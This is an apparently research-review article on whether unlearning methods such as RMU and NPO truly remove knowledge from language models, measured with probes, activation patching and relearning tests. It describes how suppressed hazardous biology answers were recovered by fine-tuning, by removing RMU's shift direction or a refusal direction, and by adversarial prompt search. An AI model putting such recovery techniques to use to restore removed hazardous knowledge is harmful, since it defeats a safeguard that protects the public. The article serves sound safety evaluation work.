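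| Athletes' real sports stayed readable after edits guided by causal tracing | Probe trained on other athletes, chance of one in three | Very little, with accuracy near 100% |
| RMU made WMDP answers almost unreadable | Chance of 25% | The letter task was too hard, or RMU disrupted the reading of the questions |
| Several image classifiers kept traces of a forgotten class | Network retrained without the class | Variation between retrained networks |
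| Five methods left Rupa and Andy's probe at 1.000 | None that separates memory from wording | The probe recognised the one secret sentence |
| A model trained to copy a clean teacher kept a trace of its secrets | Same probe on the teacher | The trace marks the openings without containing the secrets |

The experiment on athletes is convincing even without a retain-only model for comparison. A probe can't learn one athlete's sport from the sports of others, and the probe's readings matched whichever sport the model had stored, real or false.

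When a probe scores well, the experimenter has to show that it would have done worse on a model without the knowledge. When it scores near chance, the experimenter has to show that the same probe succeeds on the original model, because results from Chen and colleagues show that a probe can miss facts a model has learned.

RMU's scores of barely above 25% may be too low for a model that had only lost its knowledge of biology. Some WMDP questions are easy to guess, so a probe on a model that had never been trained on virology would probably do somewhat better. If so, RMU has disturbed the hidden states enough to also hide ordinary clues about the answers, and a score near chance reflects that disturbance as much as forgetting.

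## Why would a readable answer come back easily?

Suppose a probe has passed these checks. It decodes 60% of the forgotten answers from an unlearned model and 35% from a retain-only model, while the unlearned model answers only 27% of the questions correctly. We might expect fine-tuning to bring the answers back quickly, because the model still computes them and only fails to output them. The argument for this is good when the probe reads the last layer, but it gets weaker at earlier layers.

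### A probe on the last layer is a new output matrix

A linear probe on the last layer and the model's output matrix both multiply the final hidden state by a matrix to get scores. An attacker could therefore replace the output matrix's rows for A, B, C and D with the probe's four rows, and add the probe's four constants to those letters' scores. The model would then choose the right letter on 60% of the held-out questions, with all its other weights unchanged.

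Training the probe is a small relearning attack, in which the experimenter trains one matrix on some of the forgotten answers and tests it on others. An attacker who can change every weight has this option and many more, so a well-run attack using the same labelled questions should do at least as well as the probe.

The argument covers only the answers the probe predicts. New rows for four letters would restore multiple-choice answers, but the model still couldn't explain them. To restore written answers, an attacker would have to retrain the rows for the whole vocabulary. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* builds its generative probes this way.

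High accuracy also doesn't tell us how many training steps an attack would take. Suppose the attacker trains only the output matrix, using plain gradient descent. One step on question *i* changes the scores for question *j* by

−η (hᵢ·hⱼ) gᵢ

Here η is the learning rate and gᵢ is the model's error on question *i*, meaning its predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. The dot product hᵢ·hⱼ is large when the two hidden states are long and point in similar directions. Training on one question therefore helps with another if they share an answer and have similar hidden states.

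*Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) uses this relationship to prove that matching outputs can stop matching after further training. Suppose an unlearned model and a retain-only model give identical outputs on a set of questions, but the dot products between their hidden states differ. If the models still make some error on every question, there is at least one question on which a single training step will make their outputs diverge. The proof doesn't show which model will learn the forgotten answers faster.

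### Intact features and a misaligned classifier

Image classifiers provide the clearest example of forgetting confined to the last matrix. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) made classifiers forget whole classes of pictures, then trained a linear probe on the final hidden states using pictures from all classes. The unlearned networks in the table below correctly classified less than 6% of pictures from the forgotten classes, and usually almost none. The table gives the probe's accuracy on those pictures.

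| Network | CIFAR-10, 1 of 10 classes forgotten | CIFAR-100, 10 of 100 | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.9% | 66.1% |
| Retrained without the classes | 77.4% | 60.9% | 30.4% |
| Random labels | 92.5% | 72.1% | 57.8% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 66.9% | 56.9% |
| NegGrad+ (gradient ascent plus training on kept classes) | 67.1% | 62.3% | 54.7% |

Training on random labels left the forgotten classes almost as readable as in the original network. On CIFAR-10, much of the probe's accuracy doesn't depend on the network having learned the class, since the probe also scored 77.4% on the retrained network. The evidence for surviving knowledge is stronger on Tiny-ImageNet, where the probe scored at least 24 points higher after each of the three methods than on the retrained network.

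Gao and colleagues explain the gap between output and probe with neural collapse, a known property of well-trained classifiers. Late in training, the hidden states for each class gather around their average, and the class's row in the last matrix points in the same direction as that average. After unlearning, this alignment held for the kept classes but not for the forgotten one. They also prove that if the class averages stay fixed, gradient ascent turns the forgotten class's row to point exactly away from its average. Pictures of that class then match the correct label as poorly as possible, although their hidden states haven't changed.

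Running the unlearning methods on the last matrix alone confirmed that changing it is enough. With random labels on CIFAR-10, this brought accuracy on the forgotten class to 0% and left accuracy on the other classes at 93.4%, slightly better than the 92.9% from unlearning the whole network. Putting the old matrix back would completely undo this forgetting.

A language model can't forget an author's genre in quite this way. It uses the output row for "historical" in all kinds of text, so turning that row around would damage much more than the answer about Carmen Montenegro. Unlearning has to change the hidden states for the forget-set questions instead, so that the existing rows no longer produce the answer.

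### A direction that the output matrix ignores

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* contains a theorem about how a hidden state can carry an answer that never reaches the output. Call the answer S, the final hidden state R and the output matrix W. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Choose a direction *v* of length 1 in the hidden state. Moving R a distance *a* along *v* adds *a*·W*v* to the scores.
2. Softmax gives the same probabilities if every score rises by the same amount. If all the entries of W*v* are equal, the move therefore has no effect on the output.
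3. In practice the entries will differ, so let ε be half the difference between the largest and the smallest. The direction is nearly invisible in the output when ε is small.
4. Split the position of R along *v* into an average for each answer, μ_S, and a remainder, ζ, with variance τ².
5. If μ_S differs between answers, the position along *v* carries information about the answer. A small ε keeps that information from affecting the output.

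The theorem puts this in terms of mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With Z for the output token and C for the prompt, its two bounds are

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

N is the entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance if μ_S is normally distributed. If μ_S is normal with variance 9, τ² is 1 and ε is 0.01, the hidden state carries at least 1.15 nats (about 1.7 bits) of information about the answer, while the output carries at most 0.0009 nats. The bound for the hidden state doesn't depend on the output matrix W, so changing W alone can't remove the information from the hidden state.

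The theorem assumes that ζ is normally distributed, and that ζ and the part of the hidden state perpendicular to *v* are independent of both the prompt and the answer. A real language model doesn't satisfy this, because it computes the same hidden state every time it gets the same prompt, so nothing is left to vary independently. The second bound measures how much the output reveals about the answer once the prompt is known. A given prompt always produces the same output probabilities, so this quantity is zero even for an original model that answers every question correctly. The first bound doesn't help when the answers are multiple-choice letters, because μ_S can then take only four values and its entropy power is zero.

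The first two steps hold without any of these assumptions, so a hidden state can still differ between answers without changing the output. But the theorem doesn't show that any unlearning method puts the answers in a direction that leaves the output unchanged.

It also doesn't show how much fine-tuning is needed. The first bound depends on the size of the signal relative to the noise. If both shrank by a factor of ten, the hidden state would carry just as much information, and a probe could compensate with larger weights. But the signal's contribution to the dot product hᵢ·hⱼ would fall by a factor of a hundred, so plain gradient descent on the output matrix would need roughly a hundred times as many steps for the same effect. A probe with stronger regularisation, which favours large signals over faint ones, may better indicate which signals a short attack can use.

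Recovery also depends on which weights the attacker fine-tunes. When ε is zero, the gradients passed back to earlier layers have no component along *v*. Recovery along that direction has to begin in the output matrix, which many low-compute fine-tuning methods leave frozen.

### Why the argument weakens at earlier layers

A probe at layer 20 of a 32-layer model acts as a new output attached at that layer, and an attacker could use it to read the letters directly. For the model itself to answer, layers 21 to 32 have to carry the information to the output matrix, and unlearning may have changed those layers.

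An experiment in *TULIP* by Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) suggests that later layers can pass on a fact they haven't learned. The experiment used activation patching, which copies hidden states from one model or run into another. One Llama-3.1-8B had learned about all the invented authors in TOFU, and a retain-only version had never learned about ten of them. Kim and colleagues gave the retain-only model a forget-set question and the beginning of its answer. At one layer, they replaced the hidden state at the last position with the other model's state from the same layer, then let the remaining layers run.

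Without the copied state, the retain-only model predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly, since many are easy to guess from the preceding words. With a copied state from a deep enough layer, it predicted all of them. The required depth varied widely across tokens.

The later layers of a retain-only model can therefore turn a completed answer into output using general ability alone. Unlearning methods try to preserve that ability, which supports the argument. However, the copied states came from a model that still knew the answers. In an unlearned model, a probe may read an answer from a hidden state even though the answer isn't in a form that later layers can use, and unlearning may have trained those layers to suppress it.

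*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that the unlearned model's hidden states pointed in nearly the same direction as the original model's for the first two thirds of the layers, then diverged sharply. Fine-tuning might therefore need to repair only the last third to bring the answer back. But similar directions are weaker evidence than a probe that the earlier layers still hold the answer, because a small change could still remove it.

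Traces far from the output can also speed up relearning. *Lost but not erased* (2026) trained speech models on German for 8,400 updates and then on French. When trained on German again, these models reached 70% accuracy sooner than models that had started with English. Removing the earliest layers eliminated the advantage. The experiment measures relearning speed directly, but it concerns a whole language, and a model may keep a language's sounds long after losing any particular fact.

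### Fast suppression and slow drift

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* offers an explanation for why training can change a model's output long before it changes what a probe can read. The experimenters trained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in six ways, then fine-tuned them on sequences using only three of the six. The models soon stopped producing the three deleted expansions. But for orders of magnitude more training steps, a linear probe trained only on kept expansions could still identify the symbol behind a deleted one almost perfectly.

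The two changes also depended differently on the learning rate η, which the experimenters varied over a tenfold range. The time to suppress the output was proportional to 1/η, while the time to lose the internal representation was proportional to 1/η². They attribute the first change to a consistent push and the second to random noise. Each update moves a weight by about η, so *t* updates move it by ηt if they all go in the same direction, but by only about η√t if their directions are random. Moving a weight by 100η takes 100 updates with a consistent push and about 10,000 with random noise.

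A further test supported this. The experimenters changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already unlikely, and the representations still decayed on the same schedule.

They also retrained the models on the full grammar from different points in the fine-tuning, to measure how fast they relearned it. While the representations were intact, the models relearned three of the grammar's four levels much faster than a new network learned them. After the representations had decayed, the models kept this advantage only at the top level. These results, from a single training run, are the most direct support for a link between decodability and easy recovery.

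But relearning began to slow down while the probe's accuracy was still close to 100%. Further fine-tuning made the deleted expansions even less likely, and retraining had to reverse that as well. Models with nearly the same probe score therefore needed different amounts of retraining. At the lowest level, relearning always took longer than learning from scratch, because a new network learned those simple rules in very few steps.

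A model with 34 million weights, trained on English and French and then on English alone, behaved similarly. After 100 steps of English-only training, it had stopped writing French, but retraining on both languages restored its French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, it needed nearly as much training to write French again as a model that had never learned it. The experimenters tracked the representations by comparing hidden states for normal and shuffled sentences rather than with a linear probe.

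These models forgot because their fine-tuning data lacked the material, not because the training penalised it directly. Gradient ascent and NPO do penalise the forget set, and RMU directly changes the hidden states. The slow timescale may therefore apply well to training on altered text, but we shouldn't expect it to hold for the representations that RMU changes.

### Directions that the model does not use

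A probe may also read information that the model doesn't use. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) cites earlier work in which probes could read linguistic properties that a model didn't need for its task. If the original model never used the direction that the probe reads, fine-tuning can't restore the answers just by reopening an old path from that direction to the output, so it has to build a new one.

The test that gives *Amnesic Probing* its name removes what the probe reads and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. With ŵ for the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the simplest version replaces each hidden state *h* with

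h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

The new state has no component along ŵ, so this particular probe can't read the answer from it. Barez and colleagues explain that removing information tests whether the model depends on it, while activation patching tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour.

The method used to remove information can affect whether a model appears to use it. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared three methods and used the removal of random directions as a control. The older method repeatedly fits a probe and removes its direction. In two of three cases, it harmed the model's main task less than random removal did. The two newer methods didn't have this problem. A small effect may therefore mean that the removal was imprecise rather than that the model ignores the information.

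Rupa and Andy applied the formula above to Pythia-70M, which had not been through unlearning, using their probe for memorised passages. They removed the probe's direction at the fourth layer, where the signal was strongest, and the memorisation gap there fell from +0.643 to +0.161. But the model still recited the passages. The average log-probability of the passages' tokens fell by between 0.053 and 0.116 nats, which means the tokens became at most about 11% less likely on average.

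Most of what the probe could read at that layer was therefore unnecessary for recitation. The removal still affected recitation more than other text, where it raised the loss by only 0.025 nats per token. The test also didn't remove the signal from the whole network. The signal had partly returned by the sixth layer, so later layers could rebuild it from other information. The result also may not carry over to probes that read answers. A model can recite a licence without using a signal that marks the licence as familiar, but it's harder to see how a model could name an author's genre without using any information about the genre.

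Testing whether the output depends on the probe's direction would be more useful in the original model than in the unlearned one. If removing the direction from the original model destroys its right answers, that model had a working path from the direction to the output, and fine-tuning the unlearned model may only have to reopen it. Finding no dependence in the unlearned model would prove little, because suppression would also produce that result.

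Rupa and Andy's relearning tests show that recovery also depends on the attack. After they edited their tiny model, it no longer produced its secret, but the probe still scored 1.000. Training directly on the secret brought it back within one to three steps, whichever part of the network they had edited. When they trained on ordinary text from the same domain instead, the secret's probability stayed below 0.003 for all fifty steps. However, without a never-trained model for comparison, the quick recovery under direct training is weak evidence of stored knowledge.

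### How far the argument goes

A high probe score at the last layer, well above a retain-only model's, is good evidence that an attacker with labelled examples could restore the same kind of answer by retraining one matrix. It doesn't show that every attack would succeed, or that two models with equal scores would recover at the same speed. The strength of the signal, how far training has suppressed the output, and the attacker's data can all change how much effort recovery takes without changing the probe's accuracy.

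When a probe reads the answer at an earlier layer, the argument also requires that later layers can still carry the answer, or that a little training can repair them. *TULIP*'s results make this plausible for models with intact later layers, but a probe score alone can't confirm it for a particular unlearned model. A developer could reasonably use a high score at an earlier layer to decide which models to attack first, but not to estimate how many training steps an attack would need.

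## Why can knowledge return when a probe finds nothing?

After RMU, linear probes trained to predict the letter of the correct answer score barely above chance at every layer. Yet when a researcher fine-tuned an RMU model on school mathematics, the model regained most of its lost biology accuracy. These results come from different models, but they are compatible. A probe reads the hidden states a model computes for a particular set of prompts, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights used to compute them. RMU can badly disturb the hidden states while leaving most of the weights unchanged.

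### How RMU disturbs the hidden states

RMU's loss depends on the hidden states after one chosen layer. Write h(t) for the state that the model being trained computes at token t, and h₀(t) for the original model's state at the same token. In the form Li and colleagues give, the loss is

L = mean over forget-set tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α · mean over retain-set tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here u is a random unit vector, fixed throughout training, and c sets how far along u the target lies. The first term pulls the activations for every token of forget-set text towards the same point, c·u. The second keeps the activations for ordinary text, taken from Wikipedia, close to their original values, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

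RMU changes only the MLPs, the parts that process each token separately, in three layers: the chosen layer and the two below it. The other 29 layers of Zephyr-7B keep their original weights.

If the first term reached zero, every forget-set token would have the same hidden state at the chosen layer, and the layers above would have no information to distinguish one question from another. Training stops before that point, after only a few hundred updates. The hidden states keep part of their original content and gain a large component shared by all forget-set text.

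The size of this shared component matters more than its direction. Li and colleagues discovered this when they studied CUT, the early form of the method, which worked by making the hidden states longer. Models such as Zephyr rescale a hidden state to a standard length before each layer processes it. Suppose the part that depends on the question has length 1 and the shared shift has length 10. After rescaling, the question-specific part has about a tenth of its usual strength, so the next layer receives nearly the same input whatever the question is. Each layer adds its result to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so the shift also carries into later layers.

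RMU's side effects suggest that it reacts to a whole subject rather than removing individual facts. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on MMLU's general virology questions, which test knowledge the model was supposed to keep, fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about chance. Its accuracy on college biology fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%.

### Why a letter probe misses the knowledge

A shared shift can't by itself make a newly trained probe fail, because the probe can cancel it by adjusting its constants. A more likely explanation is that the unlearned model never computes the answer letter, which requires retrieving a fact and comparing the options with it. Below the changed layers, the hidden states are intact, but even the original model has probably not computed a letter by that point. Above them, the layers that would do the comparison receive distorted input. The weights that store the fact may therefore be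 unchanged even though the hidden states contain no letter for a probe to read.

A trace of the letter could also survive but be too weak for a regularised probe to detect. Training letter probes on an RMU model with the shared shift removed would help distinguish these explanations. If the probes then succeeded, the model must have started computing the answers again, or the shift must have been hiding them.

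Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai tested removing the shift in Zephyr-7B, though they measured the model's answers rather than a probe's. They estimated the shift's direction from the average difference between the original and unlearned models' hidden states on hazardous prompts, then removed that direction from the unlearned model's hidden states as it ran. *Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them* (duahaulaplanh, 2026), an article based on an undergraduate thesis, reports that this recovered about 71% of the accuracy lost to RMU on biology and about 45% on computer security. The model received no further training, so it can't have relearned the answers.

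Two later experiments checked whether removing any direction from a damaged model would help. In Gemma-2-2B, duahaulaplanh recovered 74.2% of the lost accuracy on biology and 65.8% on security by removing one direction for both subjects. Removing a random direction at right angles to it recovered almost nothing. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports the same check for an RMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where random directions had no significant effect and general knowledge stayed at the same level. The improvement was therefore specific to the direction that RMU had introduced.

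The Gemma experiment also found that the directions for biology and security were very similar, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 at many layers (1 would mean the same direction). Much of this similarity could come from how RMU chooses its targets. Li and colleagues draw the entries of the target vector u from between 0 and 1. Because the entries are all positive, two independent vectors drawn this way have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 in a high-dimensional space. In duahaulaplanh's view, the similarity is instead a sign of a single mechanism that works across subjects.

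A further analysis in the same article used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states down into more interpretable features. In the RMU model, features related to infectious diseases and medical imaging contributed to the shift. This makes sense, because the model has to detect a hazardous subject before it can disrupt its own processing of it. It also suggests why changing the text around a question might matter, as Jang and colleagues found with ELM. If the model no longer detects the subject in the same way, the disruption may be weaker.

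Removing one direction doesn't bring back all the lost accuracy, and duahaulaplanh attributes the remaining loss to deeper changes in the weights, but the remaining knowledge may still be there. For the RMU version of Llama, removing the direction recovered 57% of the lost accuracy, while fine-tuning on mathematics recovered 92%. At least a third of the lost accuracy therefore came back with fine-tuning but not with removing the direction.

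Methods other than probes may also miss knowledge that fine-tuning can recover. In *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, removing a direction produced no confirmed recovery for NPO with ILU, even after a search over 16 configurations. Fine-tuning on mathematics still raised that model's biology accuracy by 17 points, although the model wrote incoherent text.

### What the WMDP probes were meant to test

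Li and colleagues used probes to check whether an unlearned model might still know the answers and merely decline to give them. A score near chance is useful evidence for that purpose, because if RMU had only taught the model to refuse at the last step, the probes could probably have read the answer letter from earlier layers.

A later test supports them on this point. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* identified a direction that controlled refusals in the Llama model unlearned with RMU and ILU. Removing it cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but biology accuracy didn't recover, so refusal wasn't what suppressed the answers in that model. The 95% confidence interval ruled out an accuracy gain of more than 1.4 percentage points.

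One of the WMDP paper's authors replied to Arditi and Chughtai that the team had mostly considered attackers who fine-tune a model through a company's own service, so it had concentrated on probing and adversarial prompts. In that setting, the company can apply unlearning after the fine-tuning and before anyone uses the model.

Li and colleagues state that their work doesn't address relearning in models whose weights are public. To illustrate this limitation, an appendix describes how they applied an early version of the method to Mistral-7B and then fine-tuned the model on the computer security forget set, which restored its accuracy on the security questions. The fine-tuning data covered the forgotten subject, so some of the recovery may have been new learning.

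Their test with adversarial prompts was also narrow, covering only one question on biology and one on security. For each, they used an automated search for a string of characters that would make Yi-34B answer. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original model but had still not succeeded after 2,500 on the unlearned one. RMU can therefore resist an attack that changes only the prompt, but two questions are too few to show how often, and the result doesn't apply to attacks that change the weights.

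The reply is reasonable for a model that stays on a company's servers. It also means that the probe results are not evidence that an RMU model is safe to publish, since the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

### Decoding written answers

The generative probes in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* don't need the model to have compared four options. For each layer, the experimenters made a copy of the unlearned model's output matrix and trained only the copy, leaving the model frozen. The training loss for a question q with answer tokens a₁, a₂, … is

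−Σ log P(aₜ | h(q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁))

where h is the hidden state at the chosen layer after the model has processed the question and the answer so far. The sum covers only answer tokens, so the probe gets no credit for predicting the question. The experimenters trained each probe on 80% of the question-and-answer pairs, with at most 50 passes through the data, and tested it on the other 20%.

This probe has two advantages over a letter probe. It reads a new hidden state for every token in the answer, while the letter probe reads only one for the whole question. It also has far more weights. For Zephyr-7B, whose vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, the copied matrix contains about 131 million, compared with 16,388 in the letter probe.

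The experimenters applied NPO, SimNPO and RMU to a one-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU. The hidden states usually leaked more information than the answers, but the models had not forgotten much. The original model's answers implied the correct one for only 26.7% of the forget-set questions, and the unlearned models' answers still did so for 15.6% to 18.6%.

One of the MUSE news questions is about the year a television presenter hosted a particular party, which was 2005. The model answered 2004 after NPO and 2000 after SimNPO, but the probe at layer 28 decoded 2005 in both cases. Across the news questions, answers decoded from the final layers were better than the models' own for every unlearning method. Forgetting was incomplete here too, as the unlearned models' answers still contained between 39% and 53% of the words in the reference answers, compared with 64% for the original model.

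On WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions, RMU had the lowest accuracy of the methods compared, at 31.2%, against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. But when the experimenters removed the options and decoded free text from the hidden states, RMU leaked substantially more than the other two. A developer choosing between these methods by multiple-choice accuracy or letter probes could therefore pick the one that leaves the most hazardous content in the model's hidden states.

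Removing the options also changed the prompt, so the hidden states differed from those in the multiple-choice test. The reversal might have come from the changed prompt, the stronger probe or the different scoring. Determining how much each contributed would require testing a letter probe and a generative probe on matching prompts.

### Did the decoder learn the answers itself?

A decoder with 131 million weights can learn a lot from its training examples. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* reports neither a retain-only model nor a control task, so the decoded text may include material that didn't come from the unlearned model. How serious this problem is depends on the benchmark.

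For TOFU, the paper describes splitting the data by question-and-answer pair and doesn't mention keeping each author's questions together. A random split would put about 16 of an author's 20 questions in the training set and four in the test set, so the decoder could learn details about the author from the training answers. Training the same decoder on a retain-only model would show how much those answers help.

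WMDP has a similar problem because many of its questions overlap. The language model that graded the decoded answers could also give partial credit. A decoder trained on hundreds of answers about dangerous biology would learn the subject's vocabulary and might get some of that credit for text that sounds right.

This matters less for the exact wording of news articles, so the probes' success at continuing the MUSE articles is the best evidence that the hidden states themselves held forgotten content. But that experiment used only 100 passages, so an 80/20 split leaves 20 for testing. It also measured overlap in wording, and a retrained model would get some words right by chance.

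Comparing layers is a partial check that doesn't require another model. Decoders at every layer train on the same answers, so if a decoder at layer 28 does much better than one at layer 2, the difference must come from the hidden states. But later layers also represent the meaning of the question better in general, which could help a decoder guess the answer.

For RMU, the generative results are a reason to doubt the letter probes, but they don't yet measure how much knowledge survived. The evidence from removing RMU's shift is better, because that intervention used the model's own output matrix and didn't train anything on the answers.

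### Stored facts that a probe cannot read

A probe can also fail on an ordinary model that has memorised a fact perfectly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models*, using models they trained from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, giving the person's date of birth, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. In the simplest version, each person had one biography, and the sentences always came in that order.

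The models memorised the text, predicting the first token of each fact with more than 99% accuracy when given the preceding words of a biography. Allen-Zhu and Li then froze a model, except for a small adjustment to its input word vectors, and trained linear classifiers on its last layer to predict each fact from different positions in the biography. The adjustment made these probes slightly more flexible than ordinary linear ones.

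At positions early in the biography, the probe identified the employer only about 2% of the time, barely better than the 1.5% from always guessing the most common employer. Accuracy jumped to almost 100% at the token just before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned to produce the employer from the preceding details of the biography rather than from the person's name alone. An experimenter who probed only at the person's name would have concluded that the model didn't contain this information, although it could write the employer correctly a few sentences later.

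The same study gives some support to probes as predictors. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned the model on questions about half the people and tested it on the other half. It answered only 9.7% correctly, even though it had memorised every biography. When they pretrained a model on five differently worded biographies of each person, with the sentences shuffled, the probe predicted all six facts almost perfectly before the first of them appeared. After fine-tuning, this model answered 96.6% of the questions about the other half correctly. Across many versions of the training data, accuracy after fine-tuning closely followed the accuracy of a probe that received only the person's name.

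A low probe score at the name correctly predicted that fine-tuning on questions would fail, but it didn't predict that prompting with the start of the biography would bring the employer back. These models had not undergone unlearning, and the differences between them came from how they first learned the facts.

RMU starts with a model that can already answer questions about the subject. It adds a disturbance that blocks those answers, and light fine-tuning may only need to remove that disturbance. The biography model had never learned to retrieve a person's employer from their name, and fine-tuning on answers about other people didn't teach it to. A probe can score near chance on both models, but fine-tuning restores the answers only in the RMU model.

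### What a failed probe rules out

When a probe fails, training didn't find a classifier of the chosen type that could predict the answers from the model's hidden states at one layer and token position, for the prompts used. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and whether the knowledge returns depends on what the model computes with the new weights. The experimenter hasn't observed the hidden states those weights produce.

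Probing every layer can still miss knowledge because it doesn't vary the position, the prompt or the type of classifier. The biography experiment shows how much the position can matter, and the ELM result shows the same for the prompt. The type of classifier matters because some information in the activations can't be decoded linearly. For example, suppose two numbers in the hidden state are each +1 or −1, with every combination equally common, and the answer is "yes" when they match. A linear probe can get at most 75% of cases right, and logistic regression typically gets 50%, while a small neural network can get them all right.

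Average accuracy can also hide a few readable answers. If a probe could read the answers to 5% of WMDP's biology questions perfectly and guessed the rest, its accuracy would be only 28.8%. A reader could dismiss that as too close to the 25% expected by chance, even though about 64 answers would still be readable.

One successful, properly controlled probe is enough to show that information is present, but a failed probe doesn't rule out that an untested method could find it. Testing more prompts, positions and classifiers makes a failure more informative, but the result still describes only the model before an attack to recover the knowledge.

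## Which layers should be read?

Probes may fail at one layer and succeed at another, so experimenters usually train a probe at every layer and plot accuracy against depth. The plot can show where in the network a forgotten answer disappears, but its shape depends partly on the probe. Reporting only the highest accuracy will overstate how much knowledge the model has kept.

### From words to predictions

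Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models or swapped neighbouring ones. Without retraining, the altered models generally kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy, but deleting the first layer ruined it. From these and other results, they propose that a language model works in four overlapping stages.

The earliest layers join neighbouring tokens into words and names. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) found that this happens mostly in the first 6–30% of layers across twelve models, or roughly layers 2 to 10 of a 32-layer model. An invented author's name usually consists of several tokens, so a model can hardly retrieve facts about the author before it has joined them. A probe that does well at the first layer or two is probably using the wording of the question.

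The next layers build up features of the text, such as facts about the people it mentions. Probe accuracy rises here, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction. From about halfway, the model turns these features into candidates for the next token, and the last layers sharpen the choice by removing features that are no longer needed. An answer the model won't give may therefore be readable in the middle layers but not in the last ones. Lad and colleagues warn that the stages have fuzzy boundaries and that particular kinds of token may develop differently. They studied ordinary models, and unlearning could change the pattern.

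A profile from an unlearned model is most useful when compared with the original model's. If the two match until layer 24 and then diverge, unlearning probably acts in the late layers. The news question about a party in 2005 fits this pattern, since a generative probe decoded the right year at layer 28 but the model gave a wrong one. If the unlearned model's profile stays near chance where the original's rises, as it does after RMU, the answer was either lost or disturbed before that point, but the profile can't show which.

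Most models still work when a middle layer is removed, so neighbouring layers probably carry much the same information. A real signal should therefore appear in several adjacent layers, and a single high score between two low ones is more likely to be noise.

Early layers can still matter for recovery. The speech models in *Lost but not erased* relearned German in 14.3% fewer steps than models never exposed to it, an advantage that depended on their earliest layers. An audit that reads only the later layers could miss such a trace.

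### The Unlearning Depth Score

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) uses activation patching instead of a probe to read the layers. Its Unlearning Depth Score tests whether the original model can still produce an answer when it receives hidden states from the unlearned model. The score needs no training of its own, but it needs a retain-only model for comparison.

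They first separate the fact in each answer from the predictable words before it. In "predominantly writes in the genre of historical fiction", only "historical fiction" counts. The models receive the question and the correct answer together, so each token of the fact is predicted from the correct preceding text. The measurement then has four steps:

1. Run the original model and record the log-probability it gives to each token of the fact.
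2. At layer *l*, replace the hidden states that predict those tokens with the retain-only model's states. Let the remaining layers run and record the log-probabilities again.
3. Do the same with the unlearned model's states.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every layer.

With T for the number of tokens in the fact, the average drops in log-probability at layer *l* are

D_ret(l) = (1/T) Σ [log p_original(t) − log p_patched from retain-only(t)]

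D_unl(l) = (1/T) Σ [log p_original(t) − log p_patched from unlearned(t)]

A large D_ret(l) means that the original model's states at that layer carry something about the fact that the retain-only model's states lack. The score ignores layers where D_ret(l) is 0.05 or less, which on average leaves about 11 of the 16 layers in the one-billion-parameter Llama model that Lee and colleagues mainly used. At each remaining layer, the erasure ratio is

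r(l) = D_unl(l) / D_ret(l)

with negative values raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. The score for the question weights each ratio by how much the layer normally contributes:

score = Σ D_ret(l)·r(l) / Σ D_ret(l)

A score of 0 means that the unlearned model's states leave the fact as probable as the original model's own states do, and a score of 1 means that they reduce its probability at least as much as states from a model that never learned the fact. The model's overall score is the average over all questions with at least one usable layer.

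To check the score, Lee and colleagues applied it to models trained without part of the forget set. With 10% left out, the one-billion-parameter model scored 0.153 and the eight-billion-parameter model scored 0.101. Leaving out 50% raised the scores to 0.496 and 0.455. The score therefore rises roughly in line with the share of facts left out of training.

But an average can hide large differences between questions. In one model trained to answer "I don't know", the 21 yes-or-no questions averaged 0.624, while every other type scored below 0.05. The overall average was 0.076, and without the yes-or-no questions it would have been about 0.04. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" works as a denial when the answer is yes or no, and so changes deeper layers, but doesn't work as a denial when the answer is a name or a book title.

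Because the score has an upper limit of 1, it also can't distinguish clean removal from general damage. If unlearning has badly damaged a model, its states will also disrupt the original model's predictions, and the score will be as high as for clean removal. Experimenters therefore need to report general accuracy alongside the score.

Patching also leaves the original model's later layers in place, and they can still read the unpatched states at earlier positions, including those for the author's name. A low score at a middle layer could therefore mean that the unlearned state contains the answer, or only that it contains enough for those later layers to retrieve it. The difference matters because an attacker who has only the unlearned model can't use the original layers. Comparing the unlearned state with the retain-only state reduces this ambiguity but doesn't remove it.

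For WMDP, which has no retain-only model, a developer could skip step 2 and average D_unl(l) over all layers and questions. On TOFU, this simpler score ranked 150 unlearned models almost exactly as the full score did (rank correlation 0.994). It has no fixed scale, though, so a developer can use it to compare models but not to tell how close any of them is to never having learned the facts.

### How well does the score work?

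Lee and colleagues compared their score with 19 other metrics on TOFU's largest forget set. To test whether each metric detects knowledge, they used 30 models trained on data that included the forget set and 30 trained without it. They scored each metric by AUC, the chance that it correctly orders two randomly chosen models, one from each group. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect metric would score 1.

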